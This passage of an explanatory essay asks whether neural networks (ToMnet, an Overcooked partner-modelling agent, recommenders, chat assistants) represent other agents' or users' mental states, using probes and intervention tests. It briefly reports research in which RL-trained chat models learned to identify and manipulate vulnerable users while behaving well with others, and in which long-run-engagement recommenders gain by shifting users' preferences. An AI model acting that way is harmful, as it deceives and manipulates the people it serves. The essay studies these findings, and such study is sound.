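The maze is a grid of 11 by 11 squares with a few walls and four coloured objects. Each agent earns a reward for reaching its favourite object, and the episode ends when it reaches any of the four. A "character net" turns each of the agent's past episodes into a vector and sums the vectors. A "mental state net" computes a second vector from the current episode so far. A "prediction net" combines both vectors with the current layout of the maze to predict the agent's next move, the object it will take and the squares it will visit.

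Training reduces the errors in these forecasts without using labels for an agent's favourite object or beliefs. On a teleosemantic account, the function of both vectors is therefore to support forecasts of behaviour, as with Ana's vector, despite the name "mental state net".

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 others. They swapped the vectors at random between agents to measure how much the vectors mattered. The table gives the average loss for the test agents and the corresponding probability of the true move, assuming natural logarithms.

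| What the prediction net receives | Loss on the next move | Equivalent probability of the true move |
|---|---|---|
| Neither vector | 1.12 | 33% |
| Both vectors | 0.73 | 48% |
| Both, with mental-state vectors exchanged | 1.20 | 30% |
| Both, with character vectors exchanged | 1.69 | 18% |

Exchanging character vectors between agents, such as giving Ana's vector to Ben, makes the forecasts worse than an even guess among the five possible moves, which would give the true move a 20% probability. So the prediction net uses these vectors, and they can be wrong about an agent. But an exchange changes everything in the vector at once, so it doesn't show which property mattered.

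When training penalised the amount of information in ToMnet's character vector, two of the vector's numbers separated the different kinds of agent, and two others separated agents by favourite object. One kind of agent was blind and could sense only its own last move and reward. Each blind agent also had a favourite object, but its behaviour didn't reveal which, so ToMnet left the two preference numbers at their default values. By the data-processing inequality, ToMnet could not have inferred the favourite from that behaviour. Likewise, if a person's wishes never affect her clicks, an embedding learned from those clicks cannot reveal them.

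ToMnet also split the agents that could see but had no memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about. When they gave the prediction net the average vector of each group, it predicted that one group would explore clockwise and the other anticlockwise. This is some evidence that the system uses the arrangement of the vectors, as structural theories require.

### A false-belief test

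To test whether children understand false beliefs, psychologists tell them a story in which Sally leaves an object somewhere and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A child who understands will expect Sally to look where she left it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of the false-belief test for the maze. Each agent had to visit a star before collecting its favourite object, and when it reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would swap places. An agent that could see two squares in each direction noticed the swap only if it happened nearby, and otherwise carried on towards the object's old location. ToMnet received the whole maze, including the new positions, so in those cases it had to predict that the agent would head for a place the object had already left.

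The network did this fairly well. Its forecasts changed when objects moved within an agent's view and changed much less when they moved farther away, although it didn't learn a sharp limit to what the agent could see. It also handled agents with different fields of view, which it had to infer from their past behaviour. The researchers were most surprised that the same pattern appeared even when objects had never changed places during training.

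The mental-state vector may not represent beliefs, because Lurz's recipe for removing mental states from an explanation gives a rival account. In that account, the vector records where each object was when it was last within a certain distance of the agent, and ToMnet has learned that agents head for that place. The test can't distinguish the two accounts, because every false belief in it arose when an object moved out of sight. An experimenter could separate them by adding new causes of error, as we did with Ana's mislabelled clip. For example, they could disguise one object as another. If ToMnet then predicted the agents' mistakes without further training, the case that the vector represents beliefs would be much stronger.

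In another version, the researchers trained the agents to report where they took each object to be, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. ToMnet was now trained to match something closer to a belief. But the agents' reports and moves were separate readouts of the same memory, so the reports had no influence on the moves. An agent's reports and actions could therefore be inconsistent, much like Ana's survey answers and clicks. Rabinowitz and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on access to other agents' beliefs, which is far harder to get outside a simulation.

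Later researchers have been more sceptical. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) repeated the false-belief test with a variant called ToMnet-N and attributed the network's success mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which came from false-belief scenarios. This objection is weaker against the original ToMnet, which produced the same pattern of forecasts without training on such scenarios.

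*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) compared a network that predicted only behaviour with one that also learned to predict beliefs. Learning to predict beliefs raised accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points, from 67.6% to 69.5%. These figures fit two explanations. Belief-like states may help little with predicting behaviour in such simple settings, so training on behaviour does little to make a network form them. Alternatively, the network trained only on behaviour may have already formed them.

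### Partners in a kitchen

An agent that must act on what it has learned about someone else is closer to a network that runs Ana's feed. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained such an agent in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), using Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks make soup together. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state of 128 numbers from one step to the next and updates it with each new observation.

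The agent's partner is another program that can either prepare ingredients or serve soup. Partners differ in how fast they are at each task, and the agent can order its partner to switch tasks. Apart from some early rewards for useful steps, the agent is rewarded only for the soup the two deliver. Training includes no labels for the partner's speeds.

The agent learned to give each partner the task that partner was faster at, even with partners it had not met in training. Linear probes could read a partner's speeds from the hidden state. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent gained experience with its partner. In some episodes, the researchers replaced a partner who was good at preparing ingredients with one who was good at serving. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the hidden states moved towards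 those typical of the new kind of partner.

The researchers trained the probes on 16 of the 20 episodes with each partner and tested them on the other four. A probe could therefore have scored well by memorising the partners, just as a probe for mood can by memorising users.

The researchers also didn't edit the hidden state. They suggest that later experiments could start an agent with the hidden state from an earlier episode with the same partner. Starting it with the hidden state from an episode with a *different* partner would be a sharper test, because that is a kind of *modify* intervention. If the agent then assigned tasks as if it were working with that other partner, that would be good evidence that it uses the information.

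In a separate experiment, the agent couldn't see its partner and sensed only its own square, its orientation and what it was holding. Agents trained with a variety of partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for networks without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that these agents model their partners too. But the scores show only that the agents adapt, which they might do by a simple rule, such as taking on more of the work whenever deliveries slow down.

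The partners have no beliefs or wishes, so even a perfect result would show only that the agent represents how fast they work. A working speed, like a tendency to click, is a behavioral disposition.

### When it pays to track someone

Partner modelling was weaker under other training conditions. Probes did worse on an agent that had trained with only one partner, and worst on an agent that had trained with many partners but couldn't direct them. During the second agent's training, the researchers switched the partner's task halfway through so that the agent could observe the partner's speed at both tasks, but it had less use for this information. When the researchers made the agent itself faster, it learned a way of cooking that didn't depend on the partner.

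An example shows why these conditions matter. Suppose the pair delivers 10 soups when the partner does the task it is faster at and 4 when it does the other, and half of all partners are faster at each task. If the agent can't tell partners apart, the pair will deliver 7 soups on average, so tracking the partner's speeds adds 3. If the agent can't assign tasks, and every partner divides its time equally between them, the pair delivers about 7 soups whatever the agent has learned about its partner. Training would then do little to favour a state that tracks speed.

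These results fit teleosemantics well, because the hidden state tracks the partner most closely when doing so earns more reward. The agent that trained with only one partner is harder for the theory to explain, because training can't have selected its hidden state for telling partners apart. Yet probes read the speeds of new partners more accurately from its hidden state than from that of the agent that couldn't direct anyone. Perhaps its hidden state records how the cooking is going, which depends partly on the partner. If so, it carries information about partners without having the function of doing so. A probe can't distinguish such a state from one that does have that function.

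The same calculation applies to a feed. If the reward is clicks, showing Ana outrage clips and Ben documentaries earns 0.88 clicks per showing, and showing both the same kind of clip earns 0.81. So training favours a state that separates Ana from Ben, but not one that separates Ana from Dora, who clicks on the same things as Ana but really wants outrage clips.

If the reward were instead 1 whenever a user says a clip was what she wanted, showing Ana documentaries and Dora outrage clips would earn 1 per showing, compared with 0.5 for treating them alike. Training would then favour a state that separates them, provided something in the log reveals the difference. A policy network has an advantage over a passive forecaster because its choices affect what the log records. It could ask Ana a survey question if knowing the answer would increase later reward enough. By the data-processing inequality,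 its state still can't contain more information about what a user wants than the log does, but the network can raise that limit by collecting better evidence.

### A feed that changes its viewer

A feed can also change what people like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender trained for long-run engagement has an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy.

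Suppose Ben's outrage number rises by 0.1 each time the service shows him an outrage clip, while documentaries leave his vector unchanged. He clicks documentaries 88% of the time. He clicks outrage clips 73% of the time at first, and it takes ten showings for that rate to reach 88%. A service trained only to maximize the next click would show him documentaries, which leave his tastes unchanged. Showing him only outrage clips would earn fewer clicks at first, but the total would be higher after 25 showings, and after 100 it would be about 97 clicks, compared with 88 for documentaries. Training on the total over 100 showings would therefore favour changing his tastes.

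A service that showed everybody outrage clips wouldn't need a user state. But suppose Ben has a cousin with the same vector whose tastes never change. The service would get the most clicks by showing Ben outrage clips and his cousin documentaries, which would earn about 92 clicks per person over 100 showings. Treating them alike would earn at most 88. Training therefore favours a state that tracks how easily someone's tastes shift. The reward depends only on how a person's clicks change, so it gives the state no function beyond tracking that change, though we might describe the state as tracking a psychological trait.

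Carroll and colleagues propose estimating, before a company deploys a recommender, how it would shift users' preferences. They train a model on past interactions to predict these shifts, and compare them with "safe" ones, such as those that would happen without the recommender. In simulations, the model estimated preferences and shifts well, and recommenders that kept shifts close to the safe ones avoided manipulation while still keeping users engaged.

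In a simulation, researchers can check the estimates because they know what the simulated users prefer. But if those users choose according to their preferences by a fixed rule, none of them is like Ana, who clicks one thing and wants another. Success in the simulation is therefore weaker evidence that a model trained on real clicks would recover real people's wishes.

Acting on a forecast also makes errors harder to find. Suppose the network starts with an outrage number of 2 for Ben, when the true value is 1, and shows him ten outrage clips as a result. The clips raise his true number to 2, and the forecasts become accurate. This fits Millikan's idea of states that both describe and direct, because the network's number described Ben falsely until acting on it made it true. An engineer who checks the forecasts only afterwards will miss the original error, so she should also check them on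 users shown randomly chosen clips.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues found a similar incentive in chat assistants. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the others. The models' internal states must differ between the two groups in a way that affects the models' answers. That difference could represent something as narrow as "will give this kind of answer a high rating".

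### What chat assistants compute about their users

A chat assistant is a transformer that computes vectors for each piece of text in a conversation, layer by layer. It usually has no dedicated user vector, and information about the user may be spread across many of the vectors it computes. Its developers train it to predict text, then fine-tune it on people's rankings of its answers.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's internal vectors. They displayed the estimates beside the conversation and let people change them. Moving the vectors along a probe's direction changed the model's answers to suit the new description of the user.

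This is better evidence of use than a probe alone. However, Chen and colleagues trained their probes on conversations in which language models played different kinds of people, so the directions may reflect how a model portrays a retired teacher or a rich teenager, stereotypes included, more than what such people are like. Also, none of the four attributes is a state of mind.

In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Vera Neplenbroek and colleagues found that language models infer demographic attributes from stereotypical cues in a conversation, and that for some groups the inference persists after the user has stated a different identity. They reduced the effect on the model's answers by using a linear probe to move its internal vectors towards the stated identity. This is close to Harding's *correct* intervention, because the user's statement supplies the truth. The statement also makes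 misrepresentation easy to identify, since the model has been given the user's identity and still responds as if they belonged to another group.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention a newer method, activation oracles, which are language models trained to take another model's inner vectors as input and answer questions about them in ordinary words. An engineer could ask one whether the user is frustrated. Goldstein and Levinstein think such methods partly answer the worry that a probe finds information the model doesn't use. But an activation oracle is a powerful trained network, so an engineer would still need to check its answers by intervention, as with any powerful probe.

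*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) uses the term "redescription fallacy" for the objection that language models only predict the next word. The objection ignores fine-tuning, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The same mistake can be made about recommenders. We can check everything that Ana's two numbers do. For a deep network trained on clicks, the training objective sets the standard for error, but we have to look inside the network to learn which states it formed to meet that standard.

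### From a board game to a person

The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models really represent the world because they meet five conditions from existing theories of representation. The conditions are that a system's inner states carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share a structure with what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

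Goldstein and Levinstein's main case study is Othello-GPT, a board-game network whose predicted moves changed when researchers edited the internal states that tracked the board. Probes had identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein use the edits to answer the objection that the network merely stored the moves and the probe computed the board state. To rule out memorisation, they cite an experiment that left one of the four possible opening moves out of training. The network did equally well on games that began with that move.

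Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Some researchers think Othello-GPT chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may be present but very complex and sensitive to context. This reply is reasonable for Othello, because even a narrow rule can take the state of the board as its input.

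The argument supports the general claim that training on prediction can produce real representations, but it is harder to apply to a chat assistant's picture of Ana. Some of the evidence for shared structure comes from other models and other subjects, such as colours and directions, whereas for Ana we would want a single state to meet all the conditions. Ana's messages also don't determine her beliefs in the way that a list of Othello moves completely determines the board.

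Another study that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss helps with the second difficulty. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from processes with hidden states. The geometry of the networks' inner vectors encoded the probability of each hidden state, given the sequence so far. So a network can represent uncertainty about something for which its input gives only indirect evidence, and a user's belief might be one such thing.

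Suppose Ana tells an assistant about the outrage clip that someone had labelled "documentary", and the assistant has access to the clip's transcript. The probability that she believes the label is initially 90%. She then says she wants to cite the clip in an essay. If 20% of people who believe the label would say this, and 1% of people who don't believe it would, the probability that she believes it rises to 99%. Tracking this probability would help a network predict what she writes next and help an assistant decide whether to correct her.

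An engineer could test whether a state in the assistant represents Ana's belief by changing it to "knows it is a rant" and leaving the conversation as it is. If the state does represent her belief, the assistant should stop correcting her, but its answers to questions about the clip should stay the same. People express their beliefs far more openly in text than in clicks, so a chat assistant is a more promising place to look for such a state than a recommender.

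Good answers to questions about beliefs are weaker evidence. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) examined datasets meant to test or train reasoning about minds and found that simple rules could solve several of them without such reasoning. On Hi-ToM, one such rule scored 95% overall and 99% on the most deeply nested questions, which ask what one person thinks another person thinks, and so on. Questions about intentions were much harder to answer by shortcuts. According to the study, training on datasets with shortcuts can create a false impression of ability and may harm performance.

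Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires of their own, mainly because small changes in a prompt can change what the models do. An assistant could represent Ana's beliefs without having any itself, so an engineer can test for such representations without settling this question. But if the assistant treats Ana as mistaken under one wording and as well informed under another, the engineer can't rely on a state found with only one wording, and should repeat the intervention across different wordings and topics.

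Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that a system can meet their conditions to varying degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them. The same is true of the systems compared here.

| System | Information | Use | Function from training | Best-supported content | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click-trained recommender | Clicks, and wishes as far as they affect clicks | Yes, in every score | Forecasting clicks | Click tendency | Scoring uses relations between users and clips, but not similarity between users |
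| ToMnet | Kind of agent, favourite object, field of view | Yes, since exchanging vectors spoils the forecasts | Forecasting behaviour, and reported beliefs in one version | Tendencies to move, and perhaps what an agent has seen | Vectors group agents by kind and preference, and forecasts depend on their position |
| Kitchen agent | Partner's speed at each task | Likely, since it assigns tasks to suit the partner, but nobody edited the hidden state | Delivering soup, which favours tracking partners the agent can direct | How fast the partner works | Hidden states vary with speed, but whether the agent uses the arrangement is untested |
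| Feed trained on long-run clicks | Clicks, and how they change with what the feed shows | Yes, if it earns more by treating users differently | Collecting clicks over many showings | Click tendency, and how easily it shifts | Depends on the network |
| Chat assistant | Attributes and beliefs that show in the user's text | Yes for some demographic attributes, since steering changes the answers | Predicting text, then earning good ratings | What kind of person the user seems to be; beliefs are plausible but need testing | Strongest evidence concerns subjects other than users |
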